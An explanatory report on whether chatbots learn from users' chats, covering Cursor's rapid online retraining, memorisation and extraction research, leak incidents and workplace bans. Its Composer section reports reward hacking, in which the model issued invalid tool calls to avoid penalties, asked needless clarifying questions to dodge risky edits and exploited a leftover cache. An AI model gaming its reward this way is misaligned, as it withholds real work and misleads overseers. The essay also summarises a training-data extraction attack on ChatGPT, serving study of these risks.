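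Companies usually reply by pointing to users' controls and repeating the promise. Anthropic writes in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* that it "has never trained on enterprise data without explicit permission, and never will". A bank with a contract and a legal department can hold the company to that statement more easily than a person on a free plan could hold it to a similar one.

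A better reply is to reduce what customers must take on trust. Many of Anthropic's customers, especially in regulated industries, found its 30-day storage rule difficult to accept, so in September 2026 the company announced a system that can keep the logs in the customer's own cloud storage, under the customer's encryption keys. Automated checks look for misuse and report it to the customer, so Anthropic's staff don't need to read anything. The system addresses logging more than training. Prompts still have to reach the model, so the customer must trust whoever runs the model not to make another copy.

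Meta has tried to remove that need as well. In May 2026 it introduced Incognito Chat, which processes conversations "in a secure environment that even Meta can't see", according to Meta's *Introducing a Completely Private Way to Chat With AI*. If the system works as described, Meta can't train on these chats because it never has them in readable form. Outsiders again have to check whether it does work that way, and TechRepublic's *Meta AI Incognito Chat* (2026) still raised questions about verification in August. The protection also covers only people who choose it. Quartz (2026) pointed out that Meta may train on conversations with its AI outside the protected mode.

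People who don't want to rely on anyone's promise can download an open-weight model, one whose weights the developer has published, and run it on their own computer. Their prompts then stay on that machine, so the developer can't log them or train on them.

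## Cursor's coding models, retrained on use within hours

OpenAI updated GPT-4o about once every ten weeks, so a user's rating took a long time to affect anybody's answers. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, has cut the delay to hours. A programmer who uses Cursor in the morning may get a slightly different model by the evening, partly because of what other programmers accepted and rejected that day. Among widely used products, Cursor's probably comes closest to learning the way many people think ChatGPT does.

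### When to show nothing

Cursor Tab is a code autocomplete feature. Whenever the user types a character or moves the cursor, a model predicts what the user will do next. If the model's confidence is high enough, the editor displays a suggestion, which the user can accept by pressing Tab. In September 2025, Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain reported in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* that the model handled over 400 million requests a day.

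Wrong suggestions are distracting, and a smarter model can't avoid all of them, because sometimes nothing in the code indicates what the user is about to do. In those cases, the editor should show nothing. The programmer Parth Thakkar discovered in 2022 that GitHub's Copilot used a second, much simpler model to decide when to do this. That model calculated a score from 11 features, such as the programming language and whether the user had accepted the previous suggestion, and Copilot showed nothing if the score was below 15%. Cursor instead trained Tab itself on users' reactions.

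Jackson and colleagues explain the method with a simplified reward. The model gets 0.75 when the user accepts a suggestion, −0.25 when the user rejects one, and 0 when it shows nothing. If the user would accept a suggestion with probability $q$, showing it earns on average $0.75q - 0.25(1 - q)$, which simplifies to $q - 0.25$. Suppose a programmer has renamed a variable in two places and is moving towards a third, and there is a 40% chance that they would accept the obvious edit. Showing it earns 0.15 on average, which is better than 0. If the programmer has just opened an empty file and the chance is 10%, a suggestion earns −0.15 on average, so the model does better by showing nothing. (Cursor's real reward also takes account of the length of the suggestion and of jumps to other parts of the code.)

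Nobody gives the model the value of $q$. Training adjusts the weights by a method called the policy gradient, where "policy" means the model considered as a chooser of actions. If $x$ is the state of the user's code, $y$ is what the model does (a particular suggestion, or none), $R(x, y)$ is the reward and $J(\theta)$ is the average reward that a model with weights $\theta$ earns, then

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[ R(x, y)\, \nabla_\theta \log p(y \mid \theta, x) \right].$$

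The last factor is the direction in which to move the weights to make $y$ more likely. An accepted suggestion therefore moves the weights in that direction with a strength of 0.75, and a rejected one moves them in the opposite direction with a strength of 0.25. If users in some situation accept one suggestion in four, the one move of 0.75 cancels the three of 0.25, and the model doesn't change. If they accept more, the model becomes more likely to make the suggestion.

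The formula also explains why Cursor retrains Tab so quickly. It averages over actions chosen by the model with its current weights, so once an update changes the weights, the existing records describe the previous model's behaviour. A company that trains a chatbot can generate new data inside its own data centre. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes the usual procedure, in which the model writes new answers and a reward model scores them. Tab's rewards come directly from users, so Cursor has to release each new checkpoint to find out how people react to it. In September 2025, releasing a checkpoint and collecting the data for the next step took one and a half to two hours.

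The signal is crude. Cursor hasn't published its exact rule for what counts as a rejection, but RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes an open-source imitation. The imitation records an acceptance if the user presses Tab, and a rejection if the user makes a different edit or doesn't press Tab within ten seconds. It therefore records a rejection when a programmer looks away to answer the phone. With enough requests, such mistakes should matter little.

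The new Tab model made 21% fewer suggestions than the old one, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Users therefore accepted about as many suggestions as before, since 0.79 × 1.28 is roughly 1.01. If the old model had shown 1,000 suggestions and users had accepted 300, the new one would have shown 790 and users would have accepted about 303. Rejections would have fallen from 700 to 487. Tab had mostly learned when not to make a suggestion, although Jackson and colleagues don't say whether the two models also differed in other ways.

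### An agent with a new checkpoint every five hours

In March 2026 Cursor described a similar loop for Composer, an agent that reads files, edits them and runs commands at a programmer's request. Developers normally train such agents in simulated coding environments. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues write in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that simulating the computer is fairly easy, but simulating the person giving the instructions is not. Training on real use removes the need to simulate that person.

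Each cycle starts with billions of tokens from users' sessions with the current checkpoint. The editor records how users respond to Composer's work, and Cursor converts these responses into rewards, which it uses to adjust all of the model's weights. It then tests the new version, including on its own benchmark, CursorBench, to see whether anything has become significantly worse. If the results are good, Cursor releases the checkpoint. The cycle takes about five hours, so the company can release several versions in a day. Jackson and colleagues don't report how often it does so, or how many checkpoints fail the tests.

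Cursor reports an A/B test of Composer 1.5 in which the share of the agent's edits that stayed in the user's code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and delays fell by 10.3%. These are better measures than a thumbs-up, because a programmer who keeps bad code will usually have to deal with it later. But the first two changes are small, and Cursor's post doesn't give the number of users or a margin of error. It also doesn't specify which of these measures were part of the reward. If kept edits were, Cursor was partly testing Composer on what it had been trained to do, as OpenAI had with GPT-4o.

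### Broken tool calls and needless questions

Composer twice learned to earn a better reward without doing better work, which researchers call reward hacking.

The first case involved tool calls, the commands Composer uses to read a file or run a program. Cursor originally threw out any training example with an invalid tool call. On a task where Composer was likely to fail, a proper attempt would probably earn a negative reward, while an invalid call received no reward or penalty. Composer therefore learned to produce invalid calls on hard tasks. Cursor fixed this by keeping those examples in the data and counting them as failures.

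In the second, subtler case, Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking the user clarifying questions. Part of its reward came from the edits it made, so it couldn't be penalized for code it hadn't written. Cursor wants Composer to ask questions when a request is ambiguous, but the reward never made another question worse than a risky edit. Composer would have edited less and less, but Cursor noticed the trend while monitoring the model and changed the reward.

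Composer had learned to ask more questions because of a gap in its reward formula, and it would have asked all its users more of them. A programmer who used it during that period might have wrongly concluded that it had learned how much they liked to be consulted.

Jackson and colleagues argue that real users make reward hacking harder to get away with. In a simulation, a model that cheats gets a higher score, but a programmer with work to finish will object, so each attempt "essentially becomes a bug report". The argument has some merit. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5*, from May 2026, describes more elaborate cheating in simulated tasks. Cursor had deleted features from programs and asked the model to rebuild them, and in one case the model used a leftover cache to work out what a deleted function had looked like. No customer would have complained about that, and Cursor needed monitoring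 tools to discover it.

But the argument works only if users dislike the result, and many people liked the flattering version of GPT-4o. Programmers are better placed to object because they can see whether their code runs. Even so, according to the post, Cursor caught the clarifying questions through monitoring rather than user complaints.

### From Monday morning to Monday evening

If a programmer on Project Heron rejects Composer's edits on Monday morning, Cursor may have trained a new checkpoint on those rejections and released it to everyone by Monday evening. The programmer would then be right to think that users had changed the model that day, and that their own rejections had contributed a tiny part of the change. A secret shared with ChatGPT on Monday can't be in its weights on Tuesday, because the model finished training earlier, but that argument fails for Cursor's model.

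Cursor's loop is still not live updating, because a checkpoint's weights stay fixed while it answers requests. A programmer's actions affect only a later checkpoint, mixed with those of thousands of others. If Tab starts completing the name "heron_launch" two minutes after the programmer first types it, that is because the name is in the open file, and so in the context. Cursor also trains in large batches because the rewards are too noisy for small ones to be useful, so a single programmer's taste in variable names has little effect unless many others share it.

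The update uses more than a count of acceptances, however. Its formula includes the code $x$ and the suggestion $y$, so training on an accepted suggestion that contains a product name makes that text slightly more likely. The fast cycle doesn't settle whether a model could memorise the name this way.

The loop also did not give each user their own model. According to Dwarkesh Podcast's *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, every successful product of this type has had to learn the same thing from millions of users, and none has yet learned different things for different people. Jackson and colleagues wrote in the Composer post that they were exploring versions for particular organisations. Employees of a company with such a version could reasonably say that the model was learning from them and their colleagues.

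It isn't clear whether the Composer loop was still running in late 2026. Cursor's announcement of Composer 2.5 doesn't mention it and focuses on simulated tasks, which were 25 times as numerous as for Composer 2. By July, Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, had acquired Cursor, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). The two companies trained Grok 4.5 together, partly on "trillions of tokens of Cursor data" showing how people worked with code and agents, according to Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.5*. The usage data went into later training for an ordinary release. Composer 2.5 was still available at the time, but in November the models menu on Cursor's homepage, *AI Coding Agent for Building Ambitious Software*, listed only Grok.

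### General chatbots in late 2026

No general chatbot in wide use appears to update its weights from conversations on a cycle of hours or days. Musk came closest to claiming such updates for Grok 4.20, which went into public beta in February 2026. He promised weekly upgrades and asked users for feedback, according to BASENOR's *Grok 4.20 Is Live* (2026), a vendor's blog post that attributes the pace to a "Rapid Learning Architecture". AIgazine describes the weekly cycle as four steps: deploy, collect, learn and validate.

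Neither account establishes that the weekly changes were to the model's weights, though they may have been, as in Composer's five-hour loop. A company can also improve a chatbot every week by rewriting its instructions or giving it better tools, and xAI seems not to have published a technical description. The later versions of Grok arrived as separate releases. SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok 4.6* (2026), from 12 August, describes a long training run, then training on example answers that Grok 4.5 had generated, then reinforcement learning.

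Researchers call the wider goal continual learning, in which a model keeps gaining knowledge and skills after its release without losing those it had. People at the leading laboratories have been optimistic about it. Transformer reported in January 2026 that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, thought the problem "not as difficult as it seems", and that Anthropic researcher Sholto Douglas expected someone to solve it "in a satisfying way" during 2026. With a few weeks of the year left, no major laboratory seems to have announced a chatbot that fulfills Douglas's prediction.

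Google has come closest to live updating, but only in research. Its Titans design attaches a small memory module to a larger model. The module changes its weights in real time when it receives surprising input, while the main model's weights stay fixed. A product built this way would make the popular belief partly true. Whether one user's secrets could reach another would depend on whether users shared a module. Google's later Nested Learning design has layers that change at different speeds, so fast ones can take in new information while slow ones preserve the old. Google tested it on models with at most 1.3 billion weights, far fewer than a commercial chatbot has. Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told Transformer that Nested Learning wasn't a breakthrough and was "probably just making the model forget a little bit less".

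Other proposals look more like what Cursor did. *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* (2026) describes a cycle in which a model collects experience on the user's side, is trained on a server and is released again. *Different Feedback, Different Updates* (2026) ran two such rounds on a model with 8 billion weights, using simulated users. The model improved after the first round, and again after the second, which trained it on feedback to its new answers. *Position* (2026), a paper from the International Conference on Machine Learning, starts from the premise that deployed systems that receive a reward and can still improve typically stop learning, and argues that they never should.

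Commercial interest has gone mostly into cheaper methods. Around September 2026, Gradient Flow's *Why do our AI models stop learning the second we deploy them?* counted more than 20 startups built around some form of continual learning. The methods already in use preserve memories or revise an agent's instructions, often with a person approving each change. Gradient Flow considers routine changes to the weights harder, and guesses that they will be adopted first where there is a lot of valuable work with clear feedback. Cursor has a lot of such work.

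### Why a chatbot is harder to retrain than an autocomplete

OpenAI or Google could run something like Cursor's loop on a general chatbot. Both have the logs, the ratings and far more users, but they lack a signal as good as whether a user keeps an edit. Someone who asks for advice about a divorce may not know for a year whether the advice was good. A company that retrained every five hours on whether people liked the answer could produce another sycophantic GPT-4o before anyone noticed.

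Another difficulty is that training needs a lot of data. The Dwarkesh Podcast essay gives figures for Llama 3 70B, an older Meta model. Each token in the context takes up about 320 kilobytes of working memory, but the weights have room for only about 0.075 bits per token of training text, a 35-millionth as much. This is why a chatbot can use a name it has read once in the current conversation, while training usually needs many examples to teach a model anything. The essay says laboratories are "throwing away the most valuable data", which is an overstatement, since several of them train on chats. But it's right that they have no good way to put the lessons of one long session at one company into the weights.

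*Are we in a continual learning overhang?* argues that if recent techniques scale up, models that learn by updating their weights could arrive sooner than most people expect. One candidate technique is self-distillation, which trains the original model to make the predictions it would have made with the whole session in its context. In a scenario from the Dwarkesh Podcast essay, by the end of 2027 a user might work with an AI for a week and then give it a thumbs-up, and the base model would absorb what the AI had learned. Every user's work would then improve the model for everyone else, much as people already believe it does.

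Forgetting remains an obstacle, though developers can reduce it by mixing old training data with new, or by training a small set of additional weights and leaving the original ones unchanged. Transformer compares the second method to sticking notes in a cookbook, which works for small changes but won't turn the book into a motorcycle repair manual. Tab avoids much of the problem because it is trained for only one task.

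Poisoned input is probably a greater danger for a chatbot that anyone can use for free than for a tool whose users are trying to get their own code to work. Gradient Flow lists it among the problems companies would have to solve before letting a deployed model change routinely, along with privacy, auditing and reliably restoring an earlier version. Cursor's separate checkpoints should at least make restoring easier, because the company can keep the old file.

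Frequent retraining also makes testing harder, because an evaluation applies to only one set of weights. Cursor tests every checkpoint before release, but a test that fits into a five-hour cycle has to be largely automatic and can find only the problems it was designed to find. An outside evaluator who spent two weeks examining one version of Composer could be dozens of versions behind by the end.

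Test material can also leak into the training data. Transformer quotes the computer scientist Yejin Choi as saying that machine learning students are taught to regard mixing the two as "almost a sin". An old copy of Cursor's own code accidentally got into the training data for Grok 4.5 and gave the model an advantage on CursorBench. Cursor disclosed the mistake but could not say how large the advantage was, and it removed the data for future models.

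## Whether a conversation used in training can reach another user

Many companies train on their users' chats, but a secret in one user's chat, such as the name Project Heron, would appear in another user's answer only if five conditions were met: the company has permission to train on the chat, it selects the chat for training, its filters don't remove the secret, the model memorises it, and another user's prompt draws it out.

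If $p_1$ to $p_5$ are the probabilities of these steps, each on the assumption that the earlier ones have happened, then

$$P(\text{surfacing}) = p_1 \, p_2 \, p_3 \, p_4 \, p_5.$$

Nobody outside the companies knows these probabilities, so the ones below are invented. In the first case, an employee mentions the name in a single chat. In the second, the employer's staff paste the same header, containing the name and an internal web address, into 1,000 chats.

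| Step | Name in one chat | Same header in 1,000 chats |
|---|---|---|
| Training permitted | 0.5 | 1 (for about 500 of the chats) |
| Selected | 0.01 | 0.88 (for at least three chats) |
| Not filtered out | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Memorised | 0.001 | 0.05 |
| Drawn out by another user | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| All five | 0.00000004 (1 in 25 million) | 0.0035 (about 1 in 280) |

With these numbers, the header is nearly 90,000 times as likely to surface as the single mention. Repetition makes it more likely that some copies get into the training data and that the model memorises them. The header is also easier to draw out because only one ending fits the first half of an internal web address, whereas almost anything could follow the word "Project". A provider that removes duplicates before training would eliminate much of the difference.

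### What models memorise

Researchers have mostly studied the last two steps, usually with text from the web. In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2020), Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues got GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, to reproduce hundreds of passages from its training data word for word. Some had appeared in only one training document, though a single document can repeat a passage many times.

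Carlini, Lee and colleagues later measured what makes memorisation more likely, in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022). They tested GPT-Neo, a family of four open models trained on the Pile, an 825-gigabyte public collection of text. They gave each model the beginning of a passage from the Pile and checked whether its continuation matched the next 50 tokens exactly. A random sample would have contained hardly any passages that occur hundreds of times, so they made sure to include passages with a wide range of repetition counts.

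A tenfold increase in model size raised memorisation by 19 percentage points. The models were also much more likely to memorise text that was repeated in the training data than text that appeared only once, which they rarely memorised. The largest model completed 33% of the passages when given 50 tokens of the original and 65% when given 450. Some passages were predictable enough to complete without memorisation. GPT-2, which was trained on different data, completed about 6% of the passages, compared with 40% for a GPT-Neo model of similar size.

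These models are now old and small, and their percentages don't carry over to current chatbots. Even in 2022 the results varied widely. One model with 66 billion weights, trained on data with duplicates removed, completed a smaller share of the Pile than a GPT-Neo model with 125 million. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) reports that earlier estimates of how much training text models memorise range from 0.1% to 10%.

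The amount a model can store is also limited. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained small models on random strings, which have no patterns to learn and can only be memorised. The models stored about 3.6 bits per weight. At that rate, a model with 8 billion weights could store about 3.6 gigabytes, whereas a recent model of that size was trained on about 7 terabytes of text. Even allowing for compression, the model cannot contain most of that text.

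When Morris and colleagues trained models on enough real text, with duplicates removed, the models completed training passages no more often than passages they had never seen. This is reassuring about the average passage, but a product name takes up very little space, so a model could still have stored a particular name even though the total amount it can memorize is limited.

Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025), in *Hubble*, inserted sensitive text into training sets of 100 billion and 500 billion tokens. They concluded that when a password appears only once, a model memorises it better if the training set is smaller. They recommend putting sensitive text early in training. Developers probably do the opposite with chats, which they seem to use mainly in the second phase of training, a late phase that involves much less text.

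### Training on chats

Researchers call this kind of further training on a smaller set of examples fine-tuning. According to *TRAP* (2026), which proposes a defence against memorisation, earlier studies found that fine-tuned models leak personal information at higher rates than other models. How much a model memorises depends heavily on how the developer handles the examples.

Pappu, Porter and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring memorization in RLHF for code completion*, compared several training methods, mainly on a small version of Gemini that completes code. They generated about 6,500 Python programs, some containing invented file paths that included people's names. The model memorised 17.6% of the programs without such file paths when trained on them directly, but only 0.9% when the programs were used to train a reward model that then scored the code model's own attempts. It reproduced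 the file paths in 50% of cases after direct training and in none after training through the reward model. With the reward model, the code model learned from scores, which reflect how good an answer is but are a very poor way to convey a file path.

Some developers skip the reward model and train directly on people's preferences. With one such method, two of Google's Gemma models memorised 18% and 20% of the programs without file paths. So if an employee gives the Project Heron memo a thumbs-up, the risk depends on the provider's training method, which providers seldom disclose. Later training doesn't reliably remove what a model has memorised. After reinforcement learning on other material, the code model could still reproduce nearly half of the programs it had memorised during fine-tuning.

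More recent work by researchers at OpenAI suggests that a model often fails to learn a secret from a chat even when it is trained directly on that chat. In *Unmasking the Secret Code*, Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues (2026) took training data formatted as chats and added "canaries", which are invented records that each contain a secret. In one experiment, they trained GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, to classify bank customers' questions. Each canary had a four-digit reference code. As is common in fine-tuning, the training adjusted the weights to make the chatbot's reply more likely, but not the user's message.

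The code was always in the reply, but the researchers varied whether it was also in the user's message. When it was in both, the model learned to copy it, and could copy a new code just as well. But when they later removed the code from the message, the model showed almost no sign of having memorised it, even after 64 repetitions. When they instead blacked out the code in the message during training, the model had to supply it from memory, and had typically memorised it by 16 repetitions.

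To detect even faint traces of memorisation, they ranked all 10,000 possible codes by how likely the model was to produce them. A code with rank $r$ has an exposure of

$$\log_2 10{,}000 - \log_2 r,$$

which is 13.3 for first place and 0 for last. For codes that were visible in the message, the median exposure after 64 repetitions was below 1.2. The correct code typically ranked no higher than about 4,350th, which is barely better than chance.

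The name Project Heron is like a visible code, because the employee types it and the reply repeats it. A model trained on the exchange would learn mainly that a memo should use the names in the request. But a careless filter could make matters worse by removing the name from the employee's message and missing it in the reply. The model would then have to supply the name from memory, as it did with the blacked-out codes. The same could happen if the reply took the name from a saved memory that the provider left out of the training data.

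The measurements also changed with details that a developer might overlook. When every canary appeared four times, with its code blacked out, the median exposure was 3.4. When the researchers added canaries that appeared more often, the median for the original canaries rose to the maximum, 13.3. Schwarzschild and colleagues warn that low risk in one test is not enough evidence of low risk in another. A secret that appears only in the user's message isn't entirely safe either. *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) examines how models memorise personal details that appear only in their inputs and are irrelevant to the task, and lists repetition and model size among the factors that affect such memorisation.

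### Getting the text out

In the best-known attempt to extract training data from a chatbot, *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023) made ChatGPT abandon its usual conversational style and produce text from its training data. They recovered more than 10,000 passages for $200. They also checked 15,000 outputs for personal information, such as phone numbers and email addresses, and found that 16.9% contained real details from the training data. The method worked only on that model. They gave OpenAI 90 days to respond before publishing it.

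This result doesn't show whether ChatGPT revealed people's chats, because the researchers counted an output as training data only if they found it in nine terabytes of public web text. If ChatGPT had also produced part of somebody's private chat, they would have found no match and left it out of the count.

Later commercial models can also reproduce training text. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, recovered long passages of famous books from four of them, though most attempts yielded 10% of a book or less. Famous books are probably among the most heavily repeated texts in any training set, so they are more like the header in 1,000 chats than a single mention of Project Heron.

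Models can also reproduce material from the second phase of training. Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025) found in *Extracting alignment data in open models* that open models produce close copies of examples from fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. They estimated that comparing the text character by character would have undercounted these copies at least tenfold, because small details differed. If an example contains someone's secret, a close copy may be as bad for them as an exact one. But the method relies on control over the prompt's formatting, which users of closed models such as ChatGPT don't normally have.

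If a chatbot produces a secret, it may be a coincidence. Companies often name projects after birds, and a chatbot that has never seen the name "Project Heron" could suggest it to someone who asks for a codename. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) proposes comparing how likely a model is to produce text from its training data with how likely it is to produce similar text that it cannot have seen. In a test on ten-token passages from Wikipedia, the open model OLMo 2 reproduced unseen passages about 24% as often as passages from its training data. A two-word name is even shorter, so on its own it would be very weak evidence of a leak.

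The same comparison shows that a model can memorise text that nobody will ever extract in practice. Cooper and colleagues showed that Llama 3.1 70B had memorised passages from some books even though its chance of producing them was as low as $10^{-27}$. They could tell because the model was even less likely to produce similar text it had not seen. At that probability, it would take about 30 billion years, on average, to produce a passage once at a billion attempts per second.

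### The search for a real case

There seems to be no documented case of a general chatbot learning something from one user's chat through training and then revealing it to another user. For example, nobody appears to have shown that ChatGPT gave other users the source code that Samsung employees pasted into it in 2023.

The closest case is Iruda, a South Korean chatbot that attracted more than 750,000 users within a month of its release. Its developer, Scatter Lab, also ran apps that gave people relationship advice based on their private messages. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The First Case Where the Personal Information Protection Act was Applied*, the company trained Iruda on about 9.4 billion messages from 600,000 users of these apps. South Korea's privacy regulator found that the company had made no effort to remove names, phone numbers or addresses from the messages.

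Kim (2021) reported in The Korea Times that Scatter Lab's chatbot Iruda began giving out app users' names, addresses and bank account numbers in early 2021. The Asia Business Daily's *"Irooda Personal Information Leak... Data Must Be Disposed" Petition* reports that the company denied leaking any identifying information and claimed to have deleted names and all numbers beforehand. The regulator fined Scatter Lab 103.3 million won (about $92,900) for eight violations of privacy law. Users also brought a class action, and a Seoul court ruled on it in June 2025. Hogan Lovells' *Class Action Plaintiffs v. Scatter Lab* lists the judgment as under appeal.

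Scatter Lab's chatbot Iruda, which was trained on people's private messages, reportedly revealed some of them to strangers, but probably not because of the training. Scatter Lab had also put 100 million messages from women in their twenties into a database from which Iruda picked its replies. An address in one of those messages could appear in a reply word for word even if the model had memorised nothing. Iruda did look up its answers, as many people in the Searchlight survey thought chatbots do. People had written these messages to their partners and friends, not to Iruda.

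### Leaks that involved no training

In March 2023, some ChatGPT users saw the titles of other people's chats in their own chat history. OpenAI's *March 20 ChatGPT outage* attributes this to a bug in redis-py, an open-source library that OpenAI used with a cache. The cache stored user information temporarily so that servers didn't have to check the main database for every request, and the bug sent some of that information to the wrong people. Anyone who already suspected that ChatGPT passed on what people told it could have taken the incident as proof.

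The same bug exposed some subscribers' names, email and billing addresses, and the last four digits and expiry dates of their credit cards. The Asia Business Daily's *User Personal Information Leak* reports that South Korea's regulator fined OpenAI 3.6 million won for breaking the rules on reporting a leak, but did not find the company negligent in protecting the data. The exposed payment details suggest that the leak didn't come from training, since people don't type such details into a chat and there is no reason to train a language model on them.

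In 2025, people could use search engines to find strangers' conversations with chatbots. *Position: Privacy Is Not Just Memorization!* (2025) cites a Fast Company report that Google was indexing ChatGPT conversations, and another report that 370,000 Grok conversations had become visible on Google. Users had shared these chats through links to ordinary web pages, which search engines could index. Many users presumably thought that only the people they sent the links to would see the chats.

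A chatbot that searches the web can also find a shared chat's page and quote it to another user the same day, with no change to the chatbot's weights. The page may later enter the web text that several companies use for pretraining. Opting out of training in ChatGPT's settings wouldn't prevent this, because other companies could collect the page too.

### The case for caution

People who still won't type a secret into a chatbot can argue that, with enough users, even a rare leak would happen to someone. With the invented probabilities above, a secret mentioned once has a 1 in 25 million chance of surfacing. If 500 million people, as many as used ChatGPT each week in April 2025, each typed in one such secret, about 20 would surface. The risk to any one user would be tiny, but OpenAI could not honestly promise that no secret would ever surface.

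The risk also probably varies from person to person. *TRAP* cites an audit of medical imaging models that tested an attack for identifying whose data was in the training set. The attack barely beat chance overall but succeeded almost perfectly for some patients, who came disproportionately from under-represented groups. This is a good reason not to rely on an average. However, the audit doesn't show that anyone could have recovered those patients' scans, because identifying that someone's data was in a training set is easier than extracting it.

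Outsiders also can't run the most informative test. Carlini, Lee and colleagues concluded in 2022 that a proper audit of a large model probably requires prompting it with its own training data, because much of what it has memorised appears only after a long prompt from the original text. When the training data is private chats, only the provider can do this, because an outsider would have to guess the text to use as a prompt.

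This also makes the lack of documented cases less reassuring. A stranger who received the name Project Heron would probably assume that the chatbot had made it up, and the employee who typed it would never see the stranger's chat. Still, hundreds of millions of people have used these products, some for four years, and some secrets, such as a working password or a named person's medical history, would be obvious to whoever received them. If chatbots often revealed such secrets through training, somebody would probably have proved it by now.

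Caution makes the most sense for text that is both distinctive and repeated, such as a password in a file that a whole team pastes into its chats. The team should change that password anyway, because it is already in the provider's logs.

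## Workplace and research bans: Samsung, the NIH and CISA

From 2023 onwards, many companies and public bodies restricted chatbots to protect confidential information. An employer can object to having its secrets in a chatbot provider's logs even if it doesn't believe a model will ever repeat them, and that objection is enough to justify most of the rules. But the people who explained or reported the rules often added theories about what the chatbot would do with the information, and these theories were usually less well supported than the rules themselves.

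### Samsung's ban and its reversal

In spring 2023 Samsung Electronics found three cases in which engineers in its chip division had uploaded sensitive company information to ChatGPT for work, according to *Samsung bans AI chatbots after leak* (Jo, 2023). The material included source code and meeting notes, according to *Samsung bans use of generative AI tools* (Tech Newsday, 2023). Around the start of May, Samsung banned ChatGPT, Google's Bard and similar tools on company computers, tablets and phones. Kim (2023) reported in *Spooked by data leak, Samsung bans use of ChatGPT, other AI tools* that the notice went to a different division, Device eXperience, which makes phones and home appliances. Employees who broke the rules could be fired, according to Fortune (2023). Samsung described the ban as temporary.

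The Japan Times (2023) carried a report by Bloomberg, which had seen the memo. Samsung worried that AI companies kept the data on external servers, that it would be hard to retrieve and delete, and that other users might see it. The first two worries are about logging and were accurate. The third is about surfacing, and the reports don't explain how Samsung thought it would happen. Samsung may have imagined a model that learns from everyone who talks to it, but it could just as well have had in mind a software fault like the one that had shown some ChatGPT users the titles of other people's chats six weeks earlier.

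Samsung had also surveyed staff in April, and 65% of respondents considered such tools a security risk. We can't tell from this figure which risk they meant, because an engineer who expected either hackers to break into OpenAI's servers or ChatGPT to repeat Samsung's code to a competitor would have agreed.

The ban on ChatGPT would have been justified even on a correct account of how the product works, because OpenAI stored the chats and could train on them by default. It didn't start selling ChatGPT Enterprise, its version for large companies, until that August. A permanent ban on all generative AI would have been harder to defend, because a company can run a model on its own servers. Samsung seems to have recognised this, since Jo reported that it was building its own tools for translation, document summaries and software development.

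Three years later, on 12 June 2026, Samsung's DX division officially opened ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude to its staff after a trial with about 2,500 employees, according to Herald Business' *DX division to launch ChatGPT, Gemini Enterprise and Claude on Friday*. The chip division, where the original leaks had happened, was already using Claude and added ChatGPT on the same day, TechBriefly (2026) reported. OpenAI's *Samsung Electronics brings ChatGPT and Codex to employees* (2026) describes an agreement to provide ChatGPT Enterprise to every Samsung Electronics employee in Korea and every DX employee worldwide.

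Samsung doesn't appear to have said it was wrong about how chatbots learn. In May 2026, it said it was introducing external generative AI to speed up decisions and raise productivity, and it was still writing detailed policies for different jobs, according to Asia Business Daily's *Samsung Electronics Introduces External Generative AI In-House*. OpenAI's announcement also mentions data protection and control over who has access. By default, OpenAI doesn't train on what employees type into its business versions, but their prompts still go to servers that Samsung doesn't own. Samsung's 2023 concern about external servers therefore still applied in 2026, but the company now had an agreement with the provider and much more to gain from the tools.

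### Amazon and the banks

Amazon had warned its engineers in January 2023 not to share secrets with ChatGPT. According to *Samsung Bans Generative AI Tools Like ChatGPT After Employees Confide In Bot* (Leow, 2023), the company did so after learning that the chatbot had done very well on questions from its job interviews. That was poor evidence of a leak, because candidates discuss interview questions online and a capable model can answer many programming questions it has never seen. ChatGPT had also been public for less than two months, which left little time to train a new model on anything Amazon's engineers had typed into it.

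But Amazon's warning doesn't depend on this evidence. Engineers who pasted in confidential code were giving it to an outside company whose main investor, Microsoft, competes with Amazon in cloud computing.

JPMorgan Chase and several other large banks restricted ChatGPT at about the same time. Banks routinely limit employees' use of outside software, so they could have done this without any view on how ChatGPT learns. Cloudflare, which sells network security, points out that passing data to a language model can break the audit trail that regulations require. The same objection would apply to an online translation service that did not train on its users' data.

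### The British correction

Seven weeks before Samsung's ban, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government body that advises organisations on computer security, published a correction of the popular belief that a model might learn from people's prompts and offer the information to others. In *ChatGPT and large language models*, David C and Paul J, two of the centre's technical directors, wrote that there was "some cause for concern here, but not for the reason many consider".

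At the time of writing, a model did not automatically add information from queries for others to find. But the provider could see and stored the queries, and would "almost certainly" use them at some point to develop the service or the model. Its staff or contractors might read them. Hackers might steal them, or the provider might accidentally make them public. A company with a different attitude to privacy might also buy the provider.

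In the terms used here, David C and Paul J rejected the idea of live updating, confirmed logging, and expected later training. They thought surfacing would happen mainly through accidents and future versions. They left out product memory, which ChatGPT didn't yet have. Six days after the post, the ChatGPT bug exposed other people's chat titles, which was roughly the kind of accident they had described.

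They also noticed that a question can be sensitive even if it contains no secret, which most corporate bans didn't account for. Their example was a chief executive who asks how best to lay off an employee. A filter that removes names and passwords wouldn't help, because anyone who sees the question and knows who asked it learns about the plan.

The wording could still mislead a quick reader. David C and Paul J wrote flatly that typing something into a prompt does not put it into the model, then wrote in the next paragraph that the provider may incorporate queries into future versions. Both statements are right if the first is about the current model and the second is about later ones. A reader who remembered only the first might conclude that chatbots never learn from their users, while one who remembered only the second might feel that the original fear had been correct.

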